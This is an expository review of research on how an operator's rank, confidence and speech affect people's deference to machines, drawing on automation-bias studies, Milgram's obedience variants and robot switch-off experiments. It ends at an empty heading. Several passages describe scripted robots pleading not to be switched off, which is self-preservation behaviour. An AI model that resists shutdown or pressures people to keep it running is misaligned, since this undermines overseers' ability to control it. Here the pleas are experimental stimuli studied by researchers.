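# How a Human Operator's Authority and Way of Speaking Affect Whether People Follow a Machine

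## The operator, the machine and the listener

People take advice and instructions from machines in cockpits, clinics, warehouses and offices, and since the 1990s psychologists have run experiments on how readily people follow them. Most of these experiments put one person in front of one machine. At work, there is often somebody else in the room who runs the machine, explains its output or disagrees with it. That person's rank and manner of speaking might affect whether others follow the machine.

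Suppose a volunteer has just finished a task with a small robot. The supervisor says, "Um, I think you should probably switch it off," while the robot plays a recorded request to stay on. Researchers have staged conflicts like this in laboratories, and participants do not always obey the human. In *He said, she said, it said*, Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović (2017) describe participants who refused to switch a robot off when the experimenter had little authority and the robot belonged to their own group.

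The operator is the person who runs, supervises or presents the machine and speaks to the listener. The listener is the person who must decide whether to follow the machine. Deference means following advice or instructions instead of one's own judgement, and a listener can defer to the operator as well as to the machine.

In a conflict case, what the operator says differs from the machine's output, as with the robot. In an endorsement case, the operator supports the output or passes it on, as when a nurse tells a doctor that the software has flagged a drug interaction and that she would follow the warning. Sometimes the listener hears only from the machine. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports a series of obedience experiments. In one part, a robot gave the orders, and about half of the participants continued a tedious task after saying they wanted to stop.

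An operator's hesitation should have opposite effects depending on whether the operator contradicts or endorses the machine. A hesitant objection may increase deference to the machine because the case against it is weak, while a hesitant endorsement may reduce deference because the support is weak. The endorsement case is also harder to interpret. A doctor who accepts the flagged interaction may have followed the software, the nurse or both, and the only way to find out is to compare that doctor with others who saw the flag but heard from nobody.

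### Authority and manner of speech

Formal authority is the right to direct others that comes with a role, such as experimenter, captain or manager. Expert authority is influence that comes from a reputation for competence. People often have one without the other. The technician who maintains a hospital's diagnostic system may know more about its failures than anyone else there and still have no right to tell a consultant what to do. In a laboratory, the experimenter tends to have both, since they run the session and presumably understand the equipment, so a listener who obeys could be responding to either.

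A title of authority does little to persuade listeners who do not accept it. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes an experiment in which a robot persuaded people more when researchers presented it as a peer than as an authority. Saunderson, one of the researchers, attributed this to legitimacy, which people may grant a human supervisor but not a robot.

Researchers use the term "powerless speech" for a style full of hedges, hesitations, tag questions and similar signs of low confidence. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "maybe" or "I think". A hesitation is a pause or a filler such as "um" that interrupts speech. Where a confident supervisor would say, "Switch the robot off now," one using powerless speech would say, "Um, I think you should, uh, probably switch the robot off now, don't you?"

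Both versions ask for the same act, but "probably" can also be an honest report that the speaker is unsure, and a sensible listener gives an unsure speaker less weight. How well this works depends on the speaker's calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. A listener who discounts hedged instructions does well if the supervisor hedges only when in real doubt, but will discount good advice if the supervisor hedges out of habit or politeness. So an experimenter who finds that people comply less with hedged instructions still has to work out whether they reacted to the style or to the doubt it seemed to express.

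### Measuring deference

Compliance means doing what somebody asked, and researchers measure it as behaviour. The simplest figure is the share of listeners who comply, though even this takes some judgement. Wright, Dang and Sebo, in *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off*, had people build towers of cardboard blocks with one robot under the direction of another, until the managing robot told them to switch their partner off. The researchers coded video of 50 participants. They separated those who did exactly what the manager had asked from those who did part of it, and from those who helped the partner robot instead. (A researcher in another room steered both robots. Participants generally took them to be autonomous, so the real operator was there all along and the listeners did not know it.)

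How long people take to comply can show reluctance that a compliance rate misses. The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) reported that people hesitated longest before switching off a robot that had been purely functional until it objected. Surprise also slows people down, so the delay may not reflect reluctance.

For questions with a correct answer, researchers often have people answer, receive advice and answer again. When there are only two options, they measure how often people switch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used this design in *What is Human in Judgment?* with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also varied the adviser's "confidence",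 by which they meant whether the adviser had been through extensive testing or was still in testing. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases with the well-tested adviser and in 4.6% with the other. Among the public, the two rates were almost the same. The study tested the effect of credentials, which an operator might mention, but not the effect of tone of voice.

Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

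weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a listener looks at a photograph of a crowd and guesses 200 people. The machine estimates 300, and the listener settles on 240. The weight of advice is (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4, meaning the listener moved 40% of the way to the machine's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the listener adopted it. A second listener starts with the same guess and gets the same advice, but also hears an operator remark, "Um, that's probably about right," and moves only to 220, for a weight of 0.2. If many listeners were randomly assigned to hear the remark or not, the difference between the two groups' average weights would estimate the remark's effect. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it falls below 0 when people move away from the advice or rises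 above 1 when they overshoot it.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used crowd photographs of this sort in three experiments with 1,500 participants. In the first, everyone received the true answer as advice, and only the label differed. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11, which means participants moved about a tenth more of the distance from their first estimate to the advice. A brief description of the source can therefore change how far people follow advice, and in practice an operator often gives that description.

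Trust questionnaires are much cheaper than behavioural experiments, but they are a poor substitute. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 68 clinicians, most of them registered nurses, to accept or reject AI recommendations on 21 written cases. The clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by roughly 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). The 50% figure deserves little weight because this was a pilot with a paid online panel, and the AI was wrong on 11 of the 21 cases, an unrealistic error rate for a commercial product. The gap between the clinicians' ratings and their actions is more useful, and a similar gap appears in aviation. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000)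 describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire alert, then wrote on a questionnaire that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire. Similarly, a survey in which people say they distrust a hesitant operator would not show what they do when that operator gives an order.

### Automation bias

Deferring to a machine is often the right choice, but people can also give its output too much weight, a tendency called automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the pilots did with the false alert. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator's manner probably affects errors of commission more, because the operator can endorse or question a wrong recommendation on the screen but has no cue to speak when the machine fails to flag a problem.

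Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported the classic experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is apparently the same study in more detail. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The gauges and the map were always right.

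Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. The 65% has no control figure because students without the aid received no directives. The aid was also useful. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those who did not.

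Before the flights, the experimenter told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments could not, then withdrew to a separate station. The students remembered this warning. They even underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. An accurate warning from someone with formal authority, given some time beforehand, did not stop them from following most of the wrong directives.

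Skitka's second experiment comes closer to the question of a third party, because some of its 144 students worked alone and others worked with a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring. In this set-up, the content of what a human said mattered more than the presence of another human. Neither the co-pilot nor an instruction that students must verify every directive made a measurable difference to either kind of error. Students who heard an explanation of automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, against 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

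Later studies still find automation bias, but its size varies a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools and appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. In the aircraft task of Kahn and colleagues, members of the public abandoned their own first answer for wrong algorithmic advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets in 3.9%. Part of the gap between these rates and Skitka's 65% comes from how the studies measured the bias. Skitka's students were doing several tasks at once and had not committed themselves to an answer, whereas Kahn's participants had just given one and saw it again before they decided. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. People who can see the right answer have less reason to switch, so the cadets' lower rate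 is not clear evidence that military training reduces the bias.

Results also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Several of the nine relied on paid online workers who had no stake in the answer and little reason to check it.

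People also make the opposite mistake and refuse good advice from machines. In *We and It*, an ETH Zurich review of 118 experiments, Chugunova and Sele (2020) try to reconcile the two by suggesting that people accept algorithmic support, often too readily, as long as a human keeps the decision, but resist handing the decision over. In one set of forecasting experiments, participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred their own forecasts, although the algorithm's were better. In later experiments, more people used the algorithm when they could adjust its forecast, even slightly. Another study found that resistance to medical AI disappeared when the researchers presented the system as supporting a human clinician, not replacing one.

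That clinician is an operator. If Chugunova and Sele are right, an operator can raise acceptance of a machine before saying anything about its output, because the listener believes that a competent person makes the final decision. They call this a hypothesis that rests on relatively few studies. They also sort the experiments by whether the human or the machine makes the decision. This scheme does not separately cover a third person's rank or tone.

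## What theories of advice and obedience predict

Research on advice, obedience and groups suggests three accounts of how an operator's rank and manner affect a listener. In the accuracy account, listeners treat a confident manner as a sign that the speaker is right, so they give a confident operator more weight relative to the machine. In the entitlement account, they obey whoever seems to have the right to give orders, however accurate that person is. In the group account, they favour members of their own group, human or machine. All three could be true of one listener, but they predict different reactions when an operator's tone, rank or group changes.

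### Confidence as a sign of accuracy

Suppose a machine in a warehouse weighs a sealed box and reports that an item is missing. The operator, who watched a colleague pack the box, has his own opinion, and a dispatcher has to decide what to believe. About half the boxes that reach her are short of an item, so she starts with odds of 1 to 1. She thinks the machine is right 80% of the time. She thinks the operator is right 60% of the time when he sounds hesitant and 90% when he sounds confident. For simplicity, assume that both sources are as accurate on full boxes as on short ones and that their errors are independent, so the operator is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the machine is wrong.

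Each source then changes the odds by a factor equal to its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. The machine's factor is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds that its answer is right become 4 to 1, a probability of 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. The operator's factor is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 when he sounds hesitant and 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 when he sounds confident. The dispatcher multiplies the odds by the operator's factor if he endorses the machine's answer and divides them by that factor if he contradicts it.

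| Operator's manner | Belief in the machine's answer if he contradicts it | Belief in the machine's answer if he endorses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 4 / 1.5 = 2.67, or 73% | 4 × 1.5 = 6, or 86% |
| Confident | 4 / 9 = 0.44, or 31% | 4 × 9 = 36, or 97% |

An operator's confidence makes people less likely to follow the machine when the operator disagrees with it and more likely to when the operator endorses it, so pooling the two cases in an experiment would partly cancel out the effect.

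The effect of tone is also much easier to see when the operator contradicts the machine. Speaking confidently rather than hesitantly then lowers the dispatcher's belief in the machine by more than 40 percentage points. When he endorses the machine, the same change raises her belief by little more than 10 points, because it is already high. If she acts on the likelier answer, she goes against the machine only when a confident operator contradicts it. A researcher who recorded only whether she opened the box would find that tone made no difference when the operator endorsed the machine, even though it had raised her belief.

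Even a hesitant endorsement raises the dispatcher's belief that the machine is right from 80% to 86%, because she thinks the operator is right more often than chance. Hesitation would push her belief below 80% only if she took it as a sign that something was wrong with the machine. Suppose she thinks operators say "um, it says there's one missing" in 30% of cases where the machine is right and 60% of cases where it is wrong. Hearing this would multiply her odds that the machine is right by 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, lowering them from 4 to 2 and her belief to 67%.

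### When the operator only repeats the output

Independence is a strong assumption, because in many workplaces the operator knows about the box only from reading the screen. He would then say an item was missing whether or not the machine was right, so his agreement has a factor of 1 and belief should stay at 80%, however confident he sounds.

A dispatcher who becomes more than 80% sure is counting the same evidence twice, once from the screen and once from the operator. One who treats the operator's confident repetition as an independent opinion will be 97% sure, and will expect the machine to be wrong about one box in 37 when it will actually be wrong about one in five.

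Real operators probably fall in between. Suppose a confident operator repeats the screen half the time and otherwise relies on his own check, which is 90% accurate. When the machine is right, he agrees with it 95% of the time (50% from repeating and 45% from checking). When it is wrong, he agrees 55% of the time (50% and 5%). His endorsement therefore multiplies the odds that the machine is right by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, and belief rises to 87%, well short of 97%.

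This operator's objections, however, keep their full factor of 9 and still lower belief to 31%, because he contradicts the machine only after checking for himself. A listener who knows that an operator often repeats the screen should therefore discount his endorsements but not his objections.

### When manner deserves weight

The dispatcher is right to react to tone if the operator is correct 60% of the time when hesitant and 90% when confident. Experiments on speech suggest that people use confidence as a cue, but whether they should depends on how well the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

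Suppose instead that this operator is right 75% of the time in either tone, and sounds hesitant only when he is tired. His factor is then always 3. Belief in the machine's answer should be 57% when he contradicts it and 92% when he endorses it after an independent check. Suppose the dispatcher still assumes he is right 60% of the time when hesitant and 90% when confident. When he confidently contradicts the machine, her belief in its answer will fall to 31%, and she will side with him even though the machine is more likely to be right. When he contradicts it hesitantly, she will trust the machine too much (73% instead of 57%) but will still choose the likelier answer.

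### Obeying whoever is entitled to give orders

In the entitlement account, the dispatcher may open or close the box as the operator tells her even if she privately thinks the machine is right. The best-known evidence that people obey in this way comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962, most of them at Yale University. An experimenter told each participant, in the role of "teacher", to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram ran 23 versions, with 20 or 40 participants in each, and usually counted people as obedient if they went to 450 volts.

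Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, took the counts from Milgram's original data sheets. These are the versions that bear most directly on who gave the orders:

| Source of the orders | Participants who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter called away, reachable by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter called away, recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
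| Ordinary man whom the experimenter put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary man who proposed the shock levels himself | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two experimenters who disagreed | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Nobody, as participants chose the level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The accuracy account does not easily explain the telephone version. The experimenter knew as much about the shocks on the telephone as in the room, yet far fewer people obeyed him. Some participants also told him they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. They seem to have wanted to avoid a confrontation, which is easier at a distance. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite a calculation that supports this reading. In versions where a participant could stop without openly defying the experimenter, an average of about 11% reached the end, compared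 with 55% where stopping meant a direct clash.

Milgram took the low rate of obedience to the ordinary man as evidence that people are less likely to follow orders that have no authority behind them. Haslam and colleagues instead attribute it to the lack of explicit direction in that version, and point out that 55% obeyed an ordinary man in the other version. Their statistical model even linked orders from a peer with higher obedience, although they warn that this result may be unreliable.

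But the two ordinary men also differed in where their authority came from. The experimenter had given one of them the job of choosing the shocks, while the other had come up with a system on his own and, by Milgram's account, insisted on it throughout. This fits the entitlement account fairly well if people can get the right to give orders from whoever appointed them. An operator whom a hospital or warehouse has put in charge of a machine is in a similar position. With 20 people in each version, though, the gap between 11 and 4 is suggestive at best.

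When one experimenter told participants to stop and another told them to go on, nobody reached 450 volts, according to the traditional figure in Scientific American. Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20, because they use a second part of the session, in which participants could continue past the 150 volts where the first part ended. By either count, contradiction from a second experimenter of equal rank did more to stop people than the learner's screams.

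This is the closest Milgram came to a conflict case, but the two sides were not evenly matched, because most participants were already distressed and presumably wanted a reason to stop, which one experimenter gave them. The same problem affects a version in which the learner demanded more shocks and the experimenter forbade them. All 20 participants stopped, as the entitlement account predicts, but anyone who disliked giving shocks would also have stopped.

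### What manner does to an order

If people obey because of rank, an operator's tone should matter little. Milgram collected some evidence on this by accident when, to speed up the work, he brought in a second team with a softer, less aggressive experimenter and a tougher-looking learner. With the original team, 26 of 40 participants (65%) reached 450 volts, and with the new one, 20 of 40 (50%) did. Milgram concluded that personality was not very important, but the evidence for this is weak. Both actors changed at once, and with groups of 40 the drop could be chance or a real effect of the softer manner. In the version with two experimenters, the slightly softer man called for a stop, and participants generally followed him. His manner did not prevent this, though he was also asking for the easier thing.

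The way an operator speaks could still affect obedience by changing whether the listener hears an order. Across the 21 versions of Milgram's experiment that Haslam and colleagues analysed, 49% of participants reached 450 volts when somebody explicitly told them to increase the shocks, against 12% when nobody did. "Um, switch the robot off" is still an order, but "I think you should probably switch the robot off" sounds more like a suggestion, which the listener can decline without defying anybody. The entitlement account therefore predicts that hedges reduce compliance more than fillers do. The accuracy account predicts that a filler reduces compliance as much as a hedge if it is an equally good sign of doubt. An experimenter who used both in the same script could not separate the two explanations.

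None of these versions had a machine that gave advice, or a question with a correct answer that participants could check. Some participants may also have deferred to the experimenter's expertise. One man who obeyed instructions given by telephone explained afterwards that the professor knew better than he did. Under the accuracy account, that is a reason to defer. Milgram's results indicate that presence, appointment and clear instructions probably matter, but not how far participants were responding to rank alone.

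### Obedience or shared purpose

Milgram explained obedience as an "agentic state" in which participants saw themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and no longer felt fully responsible for what they did. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that participants were instead "engaged followers" who identified with the scientific project and continued because they believed in it. (This Haslam is Alexander, not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*.)

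Their best evidence is how participants responded to the four prompts that the experimenter used, in order, when they hesitated. "The experiment requires that you continue," which appeals to the science, often worked. Participants typically refused when they heard "You have no other choice, you must go on," the only prompt that is plainly an order. If participants were simply obeying, the order should have worked best.

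Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's explanation, reply that even a polite request from an authority can sound like a command. They add that the fourth and last prompt contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave whenever they liked. The order of the prompts is also a problem for Haslam and Reicher, because only people who had resisted the first three heard the fourth. These were the most reluctant participants, so the fourth prompt would have had a low success rate whatever its wording.

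The other evidence for engaged followership is indirect. In a test reported in *Shock Treatment*, a 2015 paper by Haslam, Reicher and Millard, observers read descriptions of the versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how strongly each would lead people to identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in the versions where the observers expected more identification with the experimenter. As *Shock Treatment* acknowledges, these estimates were made long after the event, since Milgram never measured identification. Grzyb and Dolinski also found that the observers had expected participants to identify more with the learner in one of the versions with the highest obedience, which is awkward for the theory.

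Interviews support the idea for some participants. *Engaged followership and toxic science* cites an analysis in which 11 of 46 participants (24%) said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. The other three quarters did not mention it, and people who have just done something unpleasant have an obvious motive to give a noble reason. In the paper's own first two studies, people followed unpleasant instructions further when the research seemed more typically scientific, but the third study did not replicate this result.

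In *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025), Grzyb, Dolinski and colleagues compared obedience in a memory study presented as science with obedience in one presented as a commercial marketing test. Obedience was just as high in the marketing test, which counts against the idea that people obeyed out of devotion to science. The participants may still have identified with the experimenter as a person, or with the role of a good subject.

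Milgram's explanation also has difficulties. After the experiment, he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering among themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Those who had obeyed fully assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. If they had handed over responsibility to him, they should have blamed him more, although Grzyb and Dolinski note that they may have felt differently while giving the shocks.

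Milgram's participants probably obeyed for several reasons. The competing explanations differ on what an operator should say to override a machine. If listeners follow people whose purpose they share, "stop the machine, it's about to damage the stock" should work better than "stop the machine, I'm in charge". If they follow rank instead, giving the reason should add little.

### Favouring one's own group

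Haslam and Reicher's explanation belongs to social identity theory, which holds that people are most open to influence from those they regard as part of their own group. The theory was developed for humans, so extending it to machines means assuming that people can also see a robot as a member of their group, as the participants who refused to switch off a robot on their team may have done.

The theory predicts loyalty only when people identify with the group. Haslam and Reicher's BBC Prison Study randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men did not simply adopt their roles, and they acted as a group only once they identified with it. By the same logic, a matching team shirt on a robot may have no effect unless the listener cares about the team.

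Two versions of Milgram's experiment show how ties to other people can weaken an authority. When the learner was a friend or relative of the participant, 3 of 20 people (15%) reached 450 volts. When two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to continue, 4 of 40 (10%) reached 450 volts. Neither version is a pure test of group membership, because hurting a friend is worse than hurting a stranger, and the two teachers who refused also showed that refusing was possible.

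The group account predicts that the operator's confidence matters less than which group the operator belongs to. Shared membership may also make a source seem more accurate, an effect the odds calculation can include. If the dispatcher came to see the warehouse machine as part of her team and raised her estimate of its accuracy from 80% to 90%, then after a confident operator contradicted it, she would put the chance that the machine was right at 50% instead of 31%. The group account adds to the odds calculation only if she favours the machine more than her belief about its accuracy would justify.

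### Observations that would separate the accounts

Each row below describes a change a researcher could make while keeping everything else the same, including what the listener knows about the operator's skill.

| Change | Accuracy account | Entitlement account | Group account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sounds more confident | Listeners follow the machine less in conflicts and more after endorsements | Little effect if both versions are clearly orders | Little effect |
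| Listeners learn that this operator's tone is unrelated to accuracy | Tone stops mattering | No effect | No effect |
| The operator gains the right to direct the listener | No effect | Listeners follow the operator more, whether or not the machine agrees | No effect, unless the new role makes the operator an outsider |
| The operator speaks by telephone instead of in person | Little effect | Listeners follow the operator less | Little effect |
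| The machine joins the listener's team | No effect | No effect | Listeners follow the machine more |

The effect of one influence may depend on another. For example, tone may matter only when the operator has no rank. Changing one thing at a time would not show this, so a researcher would have to test every combination of tone, rank, team and whether the operator contradicts or endorses the machine. With two levels of each, this makes 16 groups, or 640 people at 40 per group, plus more people who hear nothing from the operator.

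Asking listeners what they believe would also help. After the dispatcher has acted, the researcher could ask her, out of the operator's hearing, whether an item is missing, and pay her for a correct answer. If she put the box on the truck because the operator convinced her, she will say that it is full. If she was only obeying him, she may say that the machine was right.

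## Experiments in which a human and a robot give conflicting instructions

Sembroski and colleagues wanted to explain why people in earlier research often followed a robot's instructions, even when these were wrong, but obeyed a human experimenter who contradicted the robot. People may assume that a researcher outranks a robot, or they may see the researcher as one of their own group and the robot as an outsider. An ordinary experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the experimenter is both an authority and a fellow human.

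### Varying the experimenter's authority

Sembroski and colleagues independently varied the experimenter's authority (high or low) and the robot's group membership (in the participant's group or neutral). The experimenter and the robot then gave participants conflicting instructions. Some were about small matters, such as moving from one chair to another, and others were about important ones, such as how to diagnose and talk to patients in a simulated medical task. At the end, the experimenter told participants to switch the robot off, against the robot's instructions.

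Neither the experimenter's authority nor the robot's group membership had a main effect (a difference averaged across the levels of the other factor) on most of what participants did. The exception was whether they switched off the robot. Participants defied the experimenter and left it on when the experimenter had low authority and the robot belonged to their group.

The study's abstract gives no sample size or percentages, so "defied" could mean nearly everybody in that combination, or just more people than in the other three. It also doesn't describe how the researchers lowered the experimenter's authority. They could have changed the experimenter's title, clothes, apparent knowledge of the robot, way of speaking, or several of these.

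The result therefore doesn't show that hesitant speech makes people side with a robot. If the low-authority experimenter was introduced as a student helper, participants were responding to rank. If the experimenter fumbled with the equipment, participants may have doubted that the experimenter understood the robot. Speech alone could also have produced the result. Karli and colleagues (2023) had people cook with a robot cast as either a supervisor or a subordinate, and found that minimal changes to what the robot said altered how much authority people thought it had. But they varied the content of a robot's speech, not how hesitantly a human spoke.

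To isolate the effect of speaking style, a researcher would keep the same experimenter, title and clothes, and have the experimenter give the same order fluently to some participants and with pauses to others. The researcher would then ask participants how much authority and competence they thought the experimenter had. This manipulation check tests whether participants noticed the intended change and only that one. If the pauses lowered both ratings, the researcher would still not know whether people disobeyed because the experimenter seemed to have less authority or because the experimenter seemed less competent.

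### How much one interaction can show

The switch-off result is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. Suppose each of the four groups had 20 people, and these invented numbers left the robot on:

| | Neutral robot | Ingroup robot |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority experimenter | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
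| Low-authority experimenter | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

With the neutral robot, lowering the experimenter's authority makes no difference. With the ingroup robot, it adds 40 percentage points. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

interaction = (50 − 10) − (10 − 10) = 40 points

The interaction's standard error is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four groups, where p is the share who left the robot on and n is the group's size. This is about 16 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 72 points. Even with a pattern this striking, we could not tell whether the interaction was trivial or very large.

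The main effect of authority in the same table is 30% − 10% = 20 points, with a standard error of 8 points. An interaction in this kind of design has twice the standard error of a main effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many people. The main effect also describes these groups poorly, since authority made a difference of 0 points with one robot and 40 with the other.

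The number of outcomes is another reason for caution. Sembroski and colleagues recorded at least three behaviours: the small requests, the medical task and the switch-off. Testing the effects of authority, group membership and their interaction on each would take nine tests. If none of these effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

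This matters less if the researchers predicted the interaction in advance. They could reasonably have done so, because loyalty to a robot should show most clearly when the person opposing it has little authority. But if the effect had appeared only with the high-authority experimenter, it could have been explained just as easily by suggesting that participants resented being bossed about. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with many more people and the switch-off as the main outcome, but it does not by itself establish that operators with little authority lose control of robots.

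Some later papers describe Sembroski and colleagues' finding more broadly. McClurg and Wagner (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, summarise it as showing that people were more likely to comply with a robot they saw as having greater authority than the experimenter. But the experiment varied the experimenter's authority, not the robot's, and low authority made a difference only when the robot was in the participant's group. An engineer who relied on this summary might give a robot a grander title to make people obey it, but the experiment did not test whether that works.

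Wright and colleagues correctly identify the combination of a low-authority human and an ingroup robot, but they write that participants then tended to follow the robot. The abstract reports this tendency only for the switch-off.

### Small and important requests

The importance of the request had a more consistent effect on whether people followed the robot than the experimenter's authority did. Participants in Sembroski and colleagues' experiment typically changed chairs when the robot told them to, but typically did not follow it on the medical task.

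The penalty for a mistake could explain this even if participants trusted the robot equally in both cases. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 60% chance that the robot is right. For the chair, following the robot gains 1 point if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. For the patient, the loss is 5 points instead of 1, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. The participant should therefore change chairs but ignore the medical instruction. Following the robot on the patient has a positive expected gain only if the participant is more than 5/6, or about 83%, sure that it is right.

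The chair and patient requests also differ in ways other than their stakes. Participants probably saw the medical task as the purpose of the session and therefore the experimenter's to decide, but they may not have thought the experimenter cared where they sat. They may also have doubted that a robot knew how to talk to patients. To test importance alone, a researcher would need to keep the request the same and change only what depended on it, such as by telling some participants that the diagnosis was practice and others that a real clinic would use it.

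It is unclear how important the switch-off seemed to participants. The session was over, and leaving the robot on had no downside for them. If low authority weakens an operator's control only when little is at stake, the result is less worrying than it seems. But someone who felt sorry for the robot may have considered the switch-off the most important decision of the session.

### When a robot asks to stay on

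Other experiments on switching off a robot kept the experimenter's rank the same and varied the robot or the participant's relationship with it. The robot in these experiments usually makes a plea instead of giving advice. Unlike a medical system's recommended diagnosis, which may be evidence about the patient, a robot's statement that it is afraid gives the listener no evidence about a question with a right answer. Responses to such pleas are therefore weak evidence about automation bias, but they do show how firmly people hold to a human's instruction when a machine contradicts it.

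In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024), 106 students in Hungary each did a task with NAO, a small humanoid robot, using a board of 21 picture tiles. Before the task, the experimenter told the student to switch the robot off at the end, then moved behind a partition, saying that the robot must not be left alone. The experimenter was actually controlling the robot from a laptop. When the student went to switch it off, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

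According to the paper's abstract, 33% of the students (35 of 106) complied with the robot and did not switch it off. This figure includes students who told the experimenter they did not know what to do, as well as those who said they did not want to switch it off. After the experimenter assured them that switching it off was safe and would not harm the robot, they all did so.

The experiment does not show that a third of people side with a robot against a human. Some of the 35 resisted, at least at first, and others went back to the operator for guidance. Asking was sensible because the experimenter had given the instruction before the robot objected, and the students could not tell whether the experimenter had expected the objection. A brief reassurance was enough to get everybody to switch the robot off. There was no comparison group that asked for guidance and got none, so some of these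 students might have switched it off anyway after more thought.

The experiment also had no group in which the robot stayed silent, so it does not show how many students would have hesitated or asked for guidance without the plea. None of the students had used a humanoid robot before, and some may simply have been nervous about pressing the button. In interviews afterwards, about a quarter expressed fear, and one explanation the researchers recorded was worry about ruining the robot.

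Őrsi and colleagues varied the student's position relative to the robot. In one group, the student and the robot took turns guiding each other across the board as equals. In another, the student supervised the robot and decided whether it could make each move. In the third, the student described a route to the robot, and neither controlled the other. The researchers expected equals to give in to the plea more often than supervisors.

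Thirteen of 38 equals (34%), 10 of 35 supervisors (29%) and 12 of 33 people in the third group (36%) did not switch the robot off straight away. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between equals and supervisors runs from about 27 points higher among equals, the expected direction, to 16 points lower. The experiment found no effect of the student's position on this choice, but the groups were so small that it could easily have missed a moderate one.

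Position did seem to affect how quickly students decided. Supervisors who switched the robot off decided faster than others, and those who left it on took longer. Őrsi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that supervisors found it harder to accept that the robot could influence them. The measurements were rough because the experimenter timed everyone by hand with a phone. The average delay was 19.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 23.4, so a few very long pauses probably had a large influence on the results. The clock stopped either when the student began to press the button or when the student spoke to the experimenter, and putting a doubt into words may just take longer than pressing a button.

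The paper also reports that students who felt more tension after the plea were less likely to switch the robot off. But the four questions that measured tension included how unsure students were about switching it off and how hard they found it to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Students who told the experimenter they were unsure already counted as not switching it off, so part of this link follows from how the researchers defined the two measures. The link does not show that a tense atmosphere makes people follow robots.

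The evidence that people who like robots are more likely to leave them on is also weak. It comes from a questionnaire about negative attitudes toward robots. In a direct comparison, the scores of students who switched the robot off did not differ significantly from those of students who left it on. The difference became significant only in a statistical model that the researchers chose after trying several versions.

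### Offers, requests and instructions

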